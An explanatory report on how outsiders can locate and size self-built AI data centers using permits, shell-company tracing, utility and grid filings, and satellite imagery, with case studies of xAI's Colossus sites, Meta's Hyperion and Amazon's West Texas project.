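# Observing self-built AI data centers through power demand, permits and satellite imagery

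## What a self-built AI data center is, and what outsiders lose sight of

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence systems. Many AI firms still rent such computers from cloud companies, but more now build and own their sites, and even firms that began by renting are moving that way. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told prospective investors in 2026 that it was shifting from relying only on cloud companies toward dedicated data centers and directly leased chips, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*.

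A self-built data center is one that a firm builds, owns and uses itself. The shift from renting to self-building matters to regulators, rival governments, shareholders and any other outsiders who want to know how much computing power the firm holds, because there is no longer a supplier keeping records. The site still needs land, electricity, cooling and permits, though, and these leave traces that anyone can study.

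### What stands on the site

An AI data center computes with accelerators, which are chips specialized for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. Servers combine these chips with ordinary processors, memory and network equipment, and are mounted in racks. One common Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, around ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

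Practically all of that electricity ends up as heat. A liquid coolant absorbs the heat through metal plates on the chips and passes it to water, which carries it out of the building. Outdoors, either cooling towers evaporate some of the water, or air-cooled chillers (refrigeration units with rows of fans) blow the heat away. A substation steps high-voltage grid power down for the site. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand by for power failures. The plans for one data center in Project Rainier, which Amazon is building for Anthropic, include 238 of them. Some sites also have gas turbines that supply them directly rather than through the public grid (behind-the-meter power). Most of this equipment is outdoors, where satellites can photograph it.

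Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the computing power behind AI, counts buildings as one data center if they share a hardware owner or operator and are near each other (within 10 km, as a rule of thumb). The buildings don't have to be networked together, unlike the accelerators in a cluster, which are networked closely enough to work on one job.

### The units

A megawatt (MW) is a rate of electricity use, and a megawatt-hour (MWh) is the amount a 1 MW load uses in an hour. Seattle uses about 9 million MWh a year, which, spread over 8,760 hours, is an average draw of roughly 1,000 MW, or one gigawatt (GW). Analysts size data centers by their capacity in megawatts, but Epoch AI estimates that their average draw is 60–80% of capacity.

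IT power is what the servers and network equipment can draw. Facility power also includes cooling, losses in power conversion, and lighting. The 96 sites that Epoch AI covers total 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power. Facility power capacity divided by IT power capacity is the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness), here about 1.3. Ordinary PUE is the same ratio for energy used over time. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless there is evidence for another value.

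Announcements often don't say whether a capacity figure refers to IT power or facility power. Colossus 1 is a data center that xAI, Elon Musk's AI firm, set up in a former Electrolux building in Memphis, Tennessee. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of it and gave its capacity as "more than 300 megawatts" (Axios, *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX*, 2026). Epoch AI assumes that this is IT power, which fits its own estimate of 340 MW. If Anthropic meant facility power, a peak PUE of 1.4 would leave about 215 MW for the computers.

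Sites with the same power capacity can differ in computing speed because they use different chips. To compare them, a site's speed can be expressed in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 B200s at the site by July 2025. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same peak speed, so it counts as one H100e. A B200 counts as about two and a half. The 230,000 chips therefore equal 276,000 H100e. Ranking sites by H100e can produce a different order from ranking them by power. In November 2026, the largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* was Amazon's in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 MW of IT power, ahead of xAI's Colossus 2 with 946 MW. But Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at 1.11 million H100e and New Carlisle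 at 818,000.

Training produces a model, and inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Training xAI's Grok 4 took around 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations on about 100,000 H100e. A single chatbot query uses less energy than a microwave oven does in ten seconds, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so inference becomes a large load only when there are very many queries. Training and research can still account for most of a developer's computing. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing, including $2.38 billion to serve customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and internal use. The same chips can do either job, and Anthropic describes its own as a single shared resource.

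### Who owns, who builds, who uses

Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, is about as integrated as a data center gets. Google owns the site and the chips, which it also designed. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, as the user, but labels this "speculative". Meta is building Prometheus in New Albany, Ohio. TechSpot reported that Epoch AI estimated the site at roughly 691 MW and $18 billion. Meta relies mainly on Nvidia's chips, so at least one outside company knows what it sold Meta. xAI, now part of SpaceX, owns Colossus 2 and also buys chips from Nvidia.

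At other sites, one firm builds for another. Amazon owns New Carlisle, and Anthropic uses it. Oracle has the same role for OpenAI at Stargate Abilene in Texas, on a campus that a third company, Crusoe, is developing. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* describes a leasing strategy that Anthropic calls Anthropic Direct, in which partners provide the property, power and day-to-day operation, and Anthropic leases the computing capacity. A company that rents cloud computing may have no building of its own. Anthropic has committed to pay Google at least $111.1 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31.4 billion under long-term service contracts, whether or not it uses the services.

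A site's place in this range can change quickly. Colossus 1 was fully self-built until May 2026, when Anthropic took over all of its capacity while SpaceX still owned the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic started using the chips around June 1. It compared images from February and mid-June and found no major change apart from some solar panels next to the building. The images did not show the change of user, which Epoch AI knew about because the two companies had announced it.

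### What a supplier knows

Egan and Heim argued in 2023 that the US government should make cloud companies check the identity of customers who use very large amounts of computing power, much as banks must check their clients' identities. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) broadened this idea, describing cloud companies as intermediaries between AI developers and the state. The companies would secure the models in their data centers, keep records of who used what, verify what customers report to the government, and cut off those who break the rules.

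The supplier already knows which machines it assigned to a customer and for how long, because it has to send a bill. Multiplying the chips' speed by the time gives an upper limit on how much computing the customer did. Data from chip counters, network traffic and power draw narrow the figure down. Heim and colleagues think a supplier could probably use such data to tell large-scale training from large-scale inference without reading the customer's code. It could not tell which data the customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

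Later papers extend the role beyond training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) proposes that cloud companies watch for customers who use far more computing power to run a model than its developer used to train it, and report them to regulators unless they are trusted or authorized. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes more generally that the companies that allocate training clusters also serve inference requests, so identity checks and record keeping could in principle cover both. The 2025 proposal assumes that inference on closed models, whose developers don't release the trained parameters, happens in another company's cloud. That assumption fails when developers run their models in their own data centers.

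The table lists eight things outsiders want to know about an AI firm's computing power, and who besides the firm could know each one.

| What outsiders want to know | If the AI firm rents | If it builds, owns and uses the site |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of the site | Supplier, builder, utility, permit office | Builder, utility, permit office |
| Location | The same | The same |
| Owner | Supplier, permit office | Permit office, if the application names the real owner |
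| Capacity | Supplier, in chips; utility, in megawatts | Utility, in megawatts; chip seller, in chips sold |
| Chip type | Supplier, chip seller | Chip seller, if there is one |
| Customer | Supplier | No outside firm |
| Use (training or inference, and how much) | Supplier, roughly | No outside firm |
| Timing | Supplier, to the hour; builder and utility, for the opening | Builder and utility, for the opening and the overall load |

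When a company integrates, outsiders therefore lose little knowledge of the physical site but nearly all knowledge of what happens inside it. They lose some knowledge of which chips it uses. A firm that designs its own chips still depends on manufacturers, which know about the chips but may never learn which building they went to. Epoch AI has to infer a mix of four types of Google TPU at Omaha from which chips were available when each building opened. Its wider figures for chip sales, including those for Google's and Amazon's own designs, rest on financial reports and analysts' estimates, as The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* explains.

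Heim and colleagues saw this difficulty in 2024, when Google already ran its models in its own data centers. They want the same duties to apply to a firm that supplies only itself, so that nobody escapes them by calling its use "internal". They concede that a supplier and developer that are one firm or close partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, since both gain from fast progress. They propose outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and, in the longer term, rules that keep the two sides independent. But when an integrated firm has to report on itself, there is no second party to contradict the report.

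Anthropic's deal with SpaceX over Colossus shows how a customer's disclosures can help outsiders check and update what a data center's owner has disclosed. Before May 2026, the public breakdown of the chips at Colossus 1 came from a post by Musk on X. Anthropic then gave its own figure of over 220,000 GPUs, which Epoch AI found roughly consistent with the earlier 230,000. SpaceX's prospectus for its share sale, quoted in Willison (2026), stated a price of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and a notice period of 90 days. A revised version put the capacity at about 325,000 GPUs across both Colossus sites (robonomics, *SpaceX*). Anthropic filed its own prospectus in October, and Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared the two in *Anthropic and SpaceX*. Anthropic's prospectus showed about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery and no right to give notice before January 2027. The companies had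 amended the deal, but only Anthropic had filed the amendment, so anyone who read only SpaceX's filings would have missed it.

Renting gives a second company this information, and a government can question that company, but renting does not make the information public. Epoch AI notes that the arrangement between an AI firm and its cloud company for a given site is usually secret. Both prospectuses exist because the companies wanted to sell shares, and Tom's Hardware points out that even Anthropic's does not break down the company's capacity by chip or give a figure in gigawatts. The cloud company may also not be very independent. Anthropic warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are simultaneously its investors, customers, suppliers, distributors and competitors.

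### Are a few large owners easier to watch?

One can argue that integration helps outsiders, because a developer that gathers its chips on three campuses of its own may well be easier to follow than one that rents a share of fifty buildings. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) observes that only a few companies can train a model at the frontier, and only once or twice a year, so a regulator can supervise them with rules that don't affect the rest of the industry. If those companies also own their data centers, the regulator has only a few sites to track and no contracts to sort through. Size also helps, because the cooling equipment makes gigawatt sites hard to hide, while Epoch AI's searches more easily miss sites under 100 MW.

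Oversight through suppliers also has the weakness that it depends on their cooperation, as *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) points out. The review lists satellite images, infrared imaging and energy-use monitoring as ways for authorities to find suppliers that do not cooperate. These methods work just as well on a firm that has no supplier.

Some integrated firms also disclose details of their data centers themselves. Musk published his chip counts although no customer or law required him to. SpaceX states in its prospectus that Grok 5 "is currently being trained at COLOSSUS II", which shows how the site is being used and when, two of the things outsiders otherwise find hardest to learn.

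This reply seems right about existence, location and size in megawatts. For the rest, it depends on owners being willing to speak and being honest. With a short list of owners, a regulator knows whom to ask but has no way to check the answers. Owners also differ widely in what they volunteer. For Colossus 1, Epoch AI can cite Musk's breakdown and Anthropic's announcement alongside permits and an electricity provider's disclosure, but for Omaha it lists only a draft air permit with details of the cooling towers.

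## Finding the sites, and the ones that are missed

Nobody publishes a complete list of data centers. Google lists its own, and directories such as Data Center Map and Baxtel gather locations from permits and news. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says such listings vary in completeness and accuracy, so an outsider has to find a self-built site before measuring anything about it. The search usually starts with text, because a whole country is too large to search by satellite image without some idea of where to look.

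### From a hint to an address

Epoch AI gets its leads from company announcements, news reports, social media and other people's databases. The New York Times first alerted it to Amazon's sites in Mississippi, and the data provider Aterio reported Goodnight, a data center that Crusoe is developing. The researchers also find sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus in a New Albany business park, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites. Such finds are probably common, since many new data centers cluster near big power lines and fiber networks, as Epoch AI's *Data centers* notes.

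Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes much the same work at a company that sells data on energy projects and data centers. Three people spent most of a summer on the first version of the company's list. Planned power plants appear in public, downloadable queues, but data centers have no such queue, so the team read hundreds of state environmental permits and followed up each find. Sometimes a local journalist had attended a county commission meeting where a developer asked for a zoning change, or the local government listed its other planned projects online, as in New Albany. One permit could also lead to a developer whose website advertised another twenty sites.

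A firm that builds data centers for its own use doesn't need to advertise for tenants as developers do, so its website is likely to be less informative. Its investor documents are probably less informative too. Applied Digital, which builds data centers and leases them out, gave its investors details of its Polaris Forge 1 campus in North Dakota, and Cleanview often found the exact megawatts and dates for each phase of a project in such documents. One campus is a small part of Google's or Amazon's business, so these companies have less reason to give this much detail.

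Other parties to a project also disclose information about it. The construction company Mortenson has discussed its work on Meta's Hyperion site in Richland Parish, Louisiana. For Goodnight, Epoch AI used a tax abatement agreement, in which a local government agrees to forgo some of the tax on a project for a number of years. Public bodies can't easily give up tax revenue in private, so these agreements are a good place to look for a developer's name and a description of the land.

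An announced site may not exist yet. In April 2026 Fermi America, which is planning a campus called Project Matador near Amarillo, Texas, said on its website that the first stage of construction was complete. Cleanview found from satellite images that no data center building had started to go up. Epoch AI includes a planned data center only if construction has started and the owner has a good chance of finishing it, which limits its coverage to the next two or three years. This is one reason it lists 96 sites, while Cleanview began with more than 500.

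If the text gives only a city or a county, the next step is to look through images of the area. Epoch AI does this by hand, using Google Earth and images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite mission. Sentinel-2's pixels are 10 meters wide, which is too coarse to recognize equipment but fine enough to spot bare earth where there used to be fields, and the satellites return every few days. Because the images are free, local groups can search them too. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Using Satellite Imagery for Data Center and Land Use Tracking* (2026) was a public webinar on the subject, with a speaker from an environmental justice group in North Carolina.

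Epoch AI found Amazon's site in Madison County, Mississippi, after reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in the county. In images of a large part of the county, the researchers saw a big area of freshly cleared land. When they zoomed in, they found buildings that could be data centers. They then compared a sharper image of these buildings with an Amazon data center in Indiana that they had identified earlier. The designs matched, and Epoch AI took this as confirmation.

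The match is good evidence because Amazon reuses a standard design and the researchers already expected to find Amazon in this county. Without the news report, a cleared field with some large buildings would have been much weaker evidence, since warehouses and factories start out the same way. Later, cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together distinguish a data center. Knowing a company's designs also stops helping when the company changes them. Meta has three designs on the Prometheus campus alone, according to Cleanview, and the latest are tents. A search for cleared land could also have missed Colossus 1, because xAI moved into an existing factory building.

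When Epoch AI can't find a site by looking through images, it goes back to text and uses AI tools to search for documents with a more precise address. The document it finds is often a permit.

### Owners behind other names

A researcher can find a building and still not know whose it is. Many owners apply for permits through a shell company, which has little or no business of its own and a name outsiders don't recognize. Meta has used the name Wildcat LLC. Cleanview found 312 pages about OpenAI's Stargate project in a Texas permit database under the name Longhorn Data Center. Owners may also ask local officials and contractors to sign non-disclosure agreements, which forbid them to name the company.

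Applying through a shell company hides the owner's name, but most of the rest of the application has to be accurate, because a state can't judge the pollution from generators without knowing how many there are and where they will stand. A non-disclosure agreement binds only the people who signed it, and it doesn't normally remove a permit from a state's database. Location is therefore often the best way to identify an owner. If two documents describe the same piece of land and one names the real owner, a researcher can link that owner to the other document. A familiar building design can also identify the owner, as it did in Mississippi.

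How well this works depends on what the local government puts online. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that state and local laws vary and that some construction information isn't public. Epoch AI finds even larger differences between countries. Where no permits are available and construction hasn't started, researchers may have nothing to match.

In August 2026 Cleanview used a location to link Amazon to a planned gas plant in Pecos County, West Texas. In January the state's environmental regulator had given the plant an air permit, and the developer, Pacifico Energy, had put out a press release calling the project, GW Ranch, the largest power project in the United States. Baddour, in *Country’s Largest Air Pollution Permit Issued to Power Plant for Data Centers*, reported at the time that the complex would include data centers, but outsiders didn't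 know that Amazon would own them.

In the first week of August, Amazon filed three construction permits with the state for three data center buildings, with work to begin immediately. Cleanview's *Scoop* reports that its researchers then looked for the project in satellite images and saw that land clearing had begun at the site described in GW Ranch's air permit records. They asked Amazon, which confirmed that it had acquired the site and planned to buy power from the plant. CTV News' *Amazon behind massive private gas plant for new data centres* credits Cleanview with connecting Amazon to the plant. According to Webb's *Amazon to run West Texas data center on massive gas plant* (2026), an Amazon spokesperson repeated the confirmation the following Monday.

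The construction permits named Amazon, the air permit records gave the plant and its location, and the images connected the two. Amazon's answer then confirmed what had been a strong inference. But the identification depended on Amazon filing under its own name. If it had used an unfamiliar shell company, the images would have shown the same bare ground, with nothing to connect it to Amazon. Even with Amazon's name on the permits, the public knew about the site and the plant for about seven months before it knew the owner.

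The plant would have no connection to the Texas grid, at least at first, so anyone who searched only grid connection requests could have missed it. Cleanview counts nearly 60 projects since the beginning of 2025 in which data center developers plan to generate their own power from gas. Their combined capacity would total 90 GW, though Cleanview doesn't expect all of them to go ahead.

The project's size is less certain than its ownership. The 7.65 GW figure is the combined nameplate capacity of 35 turbines, and Cleanview later clarified that the permit also describes a nominal delivered output of 5 GW. Neither number is the data center's capacity. Amazon has filed for three buildings so far, which would need only a small part of that power if they are the size that companies build today.

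By Cleanview's account, identifying Amazon took a few hours, but building the records that made this possible took thousands of hours over two and a half years. Not everyone who tracks these projects has that much time. Griffin Bird, who tracks gas plants for the nonprofit Environmental Integrity Project, told Baddour that his group was having "such a tough time staying on top of new projects."

### How much of the world's AI computing is on the map

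When Epoch AI opened its database to the public in November 2025, it covered 13 large sites in the United States. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put their combined capacity at about 2.5 million H100e, or roughly 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. By September 16, 2026, the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the worldwide total, according to Epoch AI. The estimate for November 6 is 45%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%.

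To get this percentage, Epoch AI divides the computing power of the sites on its list by an estimate of all the AI computing power in the world. Nobody can count the world total directly, so Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have delivered and adds them up in H100e. The Decoder put that total at over 15 million H100e in January 2026. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that these figures draw on financial reports, analysts' estimates and press reports.

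Both numbers in this division are estimates, and the interval is very wide. For every 100 H100e on the map, there are about 28 elsewhere if the true share is 78%, and about 233 if it is 30%. An outsider can't tell from this whether the map shows most of the world's AI computing.

Computing power can be missing from the map without being hidden. Epoch AI leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024, whether or not it knows where they are. It looks for the largest sites first, and most of the sites on its list are in the United States, so its coverage is thinner elsewhere, including in China. Some of the chips may also not be in operation yet, since Epoch AI assumes that a chip goes into use about three months after it is sold. The rise from 15% to 44% between November 2025 and September 2026 seems mostly to reflect more work by the people looking, since the buildings are unlikely to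 have become three times easier to see in that time. This suggests that further work would find more.

Sales data can also show who owns chips that nobody has located. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses this data to estimate how much computing power could be hidden. It cites Epoch AI's figures for 20.2 million AI chips, of which Epoch AI can name the owner of 15.7 million, or 78%. Epoch AI attributes 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

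This check is helpful, but less so for some firms that build their own sites. Epoch AI bases its count of xAI's chips on its study of xAI's data centers, and its count of Amazon's chips partly on its study of Amazon's. If it had overlooked an xAI site, the chips there would also be missing from xAI's total. They could still be in the worldwide sales figures, but under the wrong owner or none. Epoch AI tries to avoid circular reasoning by using only the independent parts of each dataset.

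### Why small sites escape

Epoch AI more easily misses sites under 100 MW, which get less attention from journalists and take up less land. These sites can still matter in total, since a dozen 90 MW sites would have slightly more capacity than Amazon's New Carlisle. The Federation of American Scientists adds that smaller data centers may be in existing buildings or in the middle of cities, where they may lack the features that make a large campus easy to recognize.

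Even when a researcher looks in the right place, a data center may be too small to recognize in a satellite image. In 2025, Joshua Clymer built a classifier that sorts satellite images by whether they show a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it caught every data center above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

Four sites are very few, and none is between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the test can't show where in that range the classifier starts to fail. The sample can also only include data centers that somebody had already found, which may be easier to recognize than the rest.

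Catching every large site in a sample is also easier than searching a country, where false alarms become a problem. A classifier that wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand would produce a thousand false alarms in a search of a million buildings. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, so the false alarms could easily outnumber the real finds. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore recommend satellite images as a first filter, backed by other evidence.

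They also give a physical reason why sites below about 10 MW should be harder to find: their cooling equipment looks ordinary. They expect satellite images to reveal a data center of 100,000 H100e, or roughly 100 MW, if nobody is trying to hide it, because it needs so much cooling. A data center of 10,000 H100e gives off about 10 MW of heat and fits into about 2,000 square meters, but it still needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant. Among US commercial buildings, 43% of those above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A group of cooling towers next to a 2,000-square-meter building therefore stands out.

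A site with 1,000 H100e, or about 1 MW, has no cooling towers, because air-cooled chillers are enough. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use the same kind. A site with 100 H100e fits in a 12-meter container, which would cover less than a third of a Sentinel-2 pixel. Its cooling units look like the packaged air conditioners on 43% of US commercial buildings. Sharper images from a drone or an aircraft help a little at 1,000 H100e, but they also show only the outside.

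The number of places to check also grows as the sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW worldwide, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much electricity as the smallest of these. Other sources provide less information about small sites, because these employ fewer people and attract less attention.

This limit is fairly reassuring when tracking the largest AI firms, because a site with 10,000 H100e has less than a hundredth of the computing power of Colossus 2. A data center between 10 and 100 MW is probably recognizable but may be missing from Epoch AI's list because nobody has looked in the right place. A systematic search of satellite images could find many of these.

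Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100e rests on a single study. They think one study is enough to show that sites of that size can be detected, but not to establish the smallest detectable size. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may already be able to find them. The figure will also change as chips improve, because sites are detected by their heat and newer chips do more computing for the same heat. Colossus 2 has about 1,175 H100e per megawatt of IT power, according to Epoch AI, so 10 MW of the same equipment would already provide nearly 12,000 H100e.

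All of this assumes the owner isn't trying to hide the site. Concealment lets larger sites go unseen. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100e, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

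## Grid connection requests and utility filings

An outsider who has found a site still has to work out how much power it will use. The utility usually learns this before anyone else outside the company, because its engineers need to know how many megawatts a connection must carry before they can design it. Some of this information ends up in public documents, often before the data center opens. The figures normally refer to facility power, since the utility supplies the whole site.

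Utility filings are easier to link to an AI firm when the site is self-built. The utility's customer is usually the building's owner, so the filing lists either the AI firm or a shell company it owns. For a leased site, it may list only the landlord.

### From a request to a live connection

A company that wants a large amount of power sends the local utility an interconnection request. The utility, often with the regional grid operator, then carries out a system impact study, in which engineers model the grid with the new load and look for lines or transformers that would overload. If the project goes ahead, the company and the utility sign a service agreement that sets the price, the amount of power and the length of the contract. A regulator may have to approve the contract, or the power plants and lines that the utility needs to fulfill it. Finally, the utility or the customer builds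 a substation, and the utility energizes it by switching on the high-voltage supply.

The details vary by utility, but the table shows what outsiders can typically hope to learn at each stage in the United States.

| Stage | Document | Who may publish it | What it can reveal | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Application to the utility | Utility or grid operator, often only as a regional total | Megawatts wanted, target date | Customer, exact site |
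| Study | System impact study | Utility, often only in summary | Lines and substations needed, their cost | The full study |
| Service agreement | Contract between utility and customer | State regulator, if the utility files it | Length, minimum payments | Load in megawatts, price |
| Approval | Application, testimony and order | State regulator, or the board of a public utility | Plants, lines, dates, sometimes the customer | Load in megawatts |
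| Construction | Permits, progress reports | Local government, utility | Position of the substation | Its capacity |
| Connection | Utility's announcement, if there is one | Utility | Megawatts available, date | Actual consumption |

The request is the hardest of these to obtain. PJM runs the grid in a region that stretches from New Jersey to Illinois. A utility that already takes service from PJM can notify it of a new load and amend an existing agreement, according to *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), issued by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees electricity transmission between states. PJM's records can therefore include a data center in a utility's expected growth without listing it separately.

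### xAI's first site in Memphis

Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), a public utility, supplies Colossus 1 with electricity that it buys from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company. MLGW has published much more about xAI's connection than utilities normally do about a customer.

The factory that xAI took over originally had 8 MW from a nearby substation, and xAI wanted 150 MW by the end of 2024. On July 9, 2024, an MLGW presentation to a Memphis City Council committee listed TVA's approval of the 150 MW as pending. Opponents of the project cited the slides that month in the Memphis Coalition's *Comments to TVA re Request to Serve xAI* (2024). The size of the request was therefore public about two months before the data center started up in September, but finding it required following the committee.

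MLGW also published the main results of its impact study. One of its fact sheets lists what had to happen before xAI could have the full 150 MW: $1.7 million of work on a 161-kilovolt line, a new substation next to the building, approval by TVA's board, and an agreement that xAI would cut its consumption when the grid was short of power. Another (MLGW, 2024) mentions that the two companies had signed their service agreements but doesn't give the terms.

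TVA's board approved the 150 MW request in November 2024. Its chief executive said TVA has an obligation to serve, so "our answer will always be yes", though it can decide when and on what conditions (LPM, *TVA approves power agreement for Elon Musk's supercomputer*, 2024). MLGW can't refuse reasonable requests either. Approval in Memphis is therefore good evidence of how much power a customer asked for, but it doesn't show that anyone checked whether the customer needed it.

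Fortune (2025) reported that by January 2025 xAI had asked for another 150 MW, and that the request was still under review. In the most useful document, from May 5, MLGW (2025) reported that xAI was receiving 8 MW from the old substation and 142 MW from a new one. MLGW and TVA had finished studying the second request, and a second new substation was under construction. If TVA's board approved, MLGW expected to deliver the additional 150 MW by December, for a total of 300 MW.

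Satellite images can be used to check this. In an image from October 2025, the Federation of American Scientists identified three substations at Colossus 1, each a gray rectangular lot with steel frames and transformers. MLGW had marked two of them on its own image in July 2024, listing 8 MW for the northeast substation and 150 MW for the planned northwest one. The third, to the southeast, was about as large as the northwest one, so the Federation inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW, which matches the second request.

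This agreement is encouraging, but the test was easy. The third substation stood near another of similar size and known capacity, and MLGW had said five months before the image was taken that a 150 MW substation was coming. An analyst without those two facts would have had much less information to work with. The method also requires an outdoor substation, and in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates, the equipment may be inside a building.

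The image-based estimate of 150 MW may fairly reflect what the northwestern substation's equipment could carry, while 142 MW was what xAI was allowed to take from it. In 2024 MLGW gave that substation's planned capacity as 150 MW, and subtracting the old substation's 8 MW from the approved 150 MW leaves 142 MW. The old substation also seems to have had spare capacity, since MLGW had upgraded it to 50 MW in the summer of 2024, according to Enlit World. The Federation instead takes the difference between 142 and 150 MW as a sign that images only allow rough estimates.

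Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* concludes from images taken in May 2026 that the second new substation is complete and that the site now has 300 MW of grid power. Images can't show whether TVA gave approval, so this conclusion still depends partly on MLGW's account of the plan.

The grid figure alone would lead to an underestimate of the computing capacity at Colossus 1, because gas turbines on the site also supply power. Epoch AI estimates 340 MW of IT power, which at a peak PUE of 1.4 means about 476 MW in total. The grid supplies 300 MW, and Cleanview puts the turbines at 198 MW, for a total of roughly 500 MW.

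### Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana

Private utilities generally need a state regulator's permission to build power plants and charge their customers for them. The regulator keeps each case's documents in a file called a docket, most of which the public can read. Docket U-37425 at the Louisiana Public Service Commission covers the utility Entergy Louisiana's application to build what it needed to serve Meta's Hyperion data center.

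The Louisiana Public Service Commission gave public notice of the application on November 8, 2024, the month before Meta and the state's governor announced the project. The docket title refers only to "a single customer for a project in North Louisiana". Later documents identify the customer as Laidley LLC, a subsidiary of Meta, but there was still some doubt about whether the link to Meta was public. In a footnote to an April 2025 ruling, reproduced in the commission's *Referral of Interlocutory Ruling to Commissioners for Immediate Review*, the judge assumed that it was, because opponents of the project had already mentioned it in a filing.

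According to the docket, Entergy asked to build three gas plants with a combined capacity of 2,262 MW, a 500-kilovolt line and new substations. Two of the plants would stand next to the data center and start up in December 2028, and the third would follow at another site a year later. The service agreement runs for 15 years, with up to three five-year extensions, according to *Direct Testimony and Exhibits of Catherine Kunkel* (Kunkel, 2025), written for two groups that wanted better protection for Entergy's other customers.

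In the public version of her testimony, the data center's load in megawatts, the number an outsider would most like to see, is redacted. So are its share of Entergy's total load and its size relative to the utility's largest existing customer on the same tariff. The testimony mentions Entergy's February 2025 disclosure that Meta had increased the planned load, but the size of the increase is also redacted.

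Some people have used the capacity of the gas plants instead, as the Alliance for Affordable Energy's *Meta, Entergy Move To Force Approval For 2.3 Gw A.I. Data Center* (2025) does in its title. The figure gives a sense of scale, but it isn't a measurement of the load. The plants join a grid that serves all of Entergy's customers, and Entergy can also supply Meta from its other plants or buy power on the market. After Meta's increase in early 2025, Entergy proposed more transmission equipment but left the three plants at 2,262 MW, so their capacity stayed the same even though the load had changed.

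Entergy doesn't know everything about its customer's plans either. Opponents asked for any analysis showing that Laidley needed a specific amount of power, and complained that Entergy produced none. They asked the commission to make Meta and Laidley parties to the case, but the judge refused because the commission could decide on Entergy's application without the two companies. Entergy had argued that the commission regulates utilities and can't force other companies to take part. The opponents conceded that they hadn't tried to subpoena Meta, so the case doesn't show how much information a determined party could have obtained.

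The commission approved the project on August 20, 2025, less than ten months after the public notice, according to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025). The figures have kept changing since. Entergy has announced an additional agreement with Meta for the same site. In January 2026 two of the opponents, the Alliance for Affordable Energy and the Union of Concerned Scientists, filed a *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement* (2026), which asked the commission to look into Meta's new financing for the project. Anyone relying on a docket should check for later filings.

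MLGW disclosed the load in megawatts but few details of the contract, whereas Entergy's case made public the plants and the length of the contract but not the load. An outsider therefore can't count on getting any particular number from a utility.

### Why the queues are too long

Total requested power is easier to find than individual requests, but it is a poor guide to what companies will build. KUT News and The Texas Tribune reported in August 2026 that the queue at ERCOT, which runs the grid in most of Texas, was about 474 GW, and that Texas was pausing approvals. The queue is about 24 times the facility power of all 96 sites that Epoch AI covers.

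Many requests in grid connection queues are duplicates. A developer that wants one 500 MW data center may not know which utility can connect it first, so it applies to four, and the queues show 2,000 MW. Other requests are speculative. A company may own land and hope to find a tenant, or to sell the land for more once it has a place in the queue. It has little reason to request less power than it might conceivably use.

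Some of this uncertainty carries over into utilities' forecasts. According to comments that FERC cites, ComEd, the Chicago-area utility, told PJM to expect 11 GW of additional demand by 2040, 6 GW more than it had forecast a year earlier. Across its whole region, PJM expected peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, including 30 GW from data centers. If the data centers aren't built, other customers may have to pay for unneeded lines, so regulators have a strong reason to screen out weak requests.

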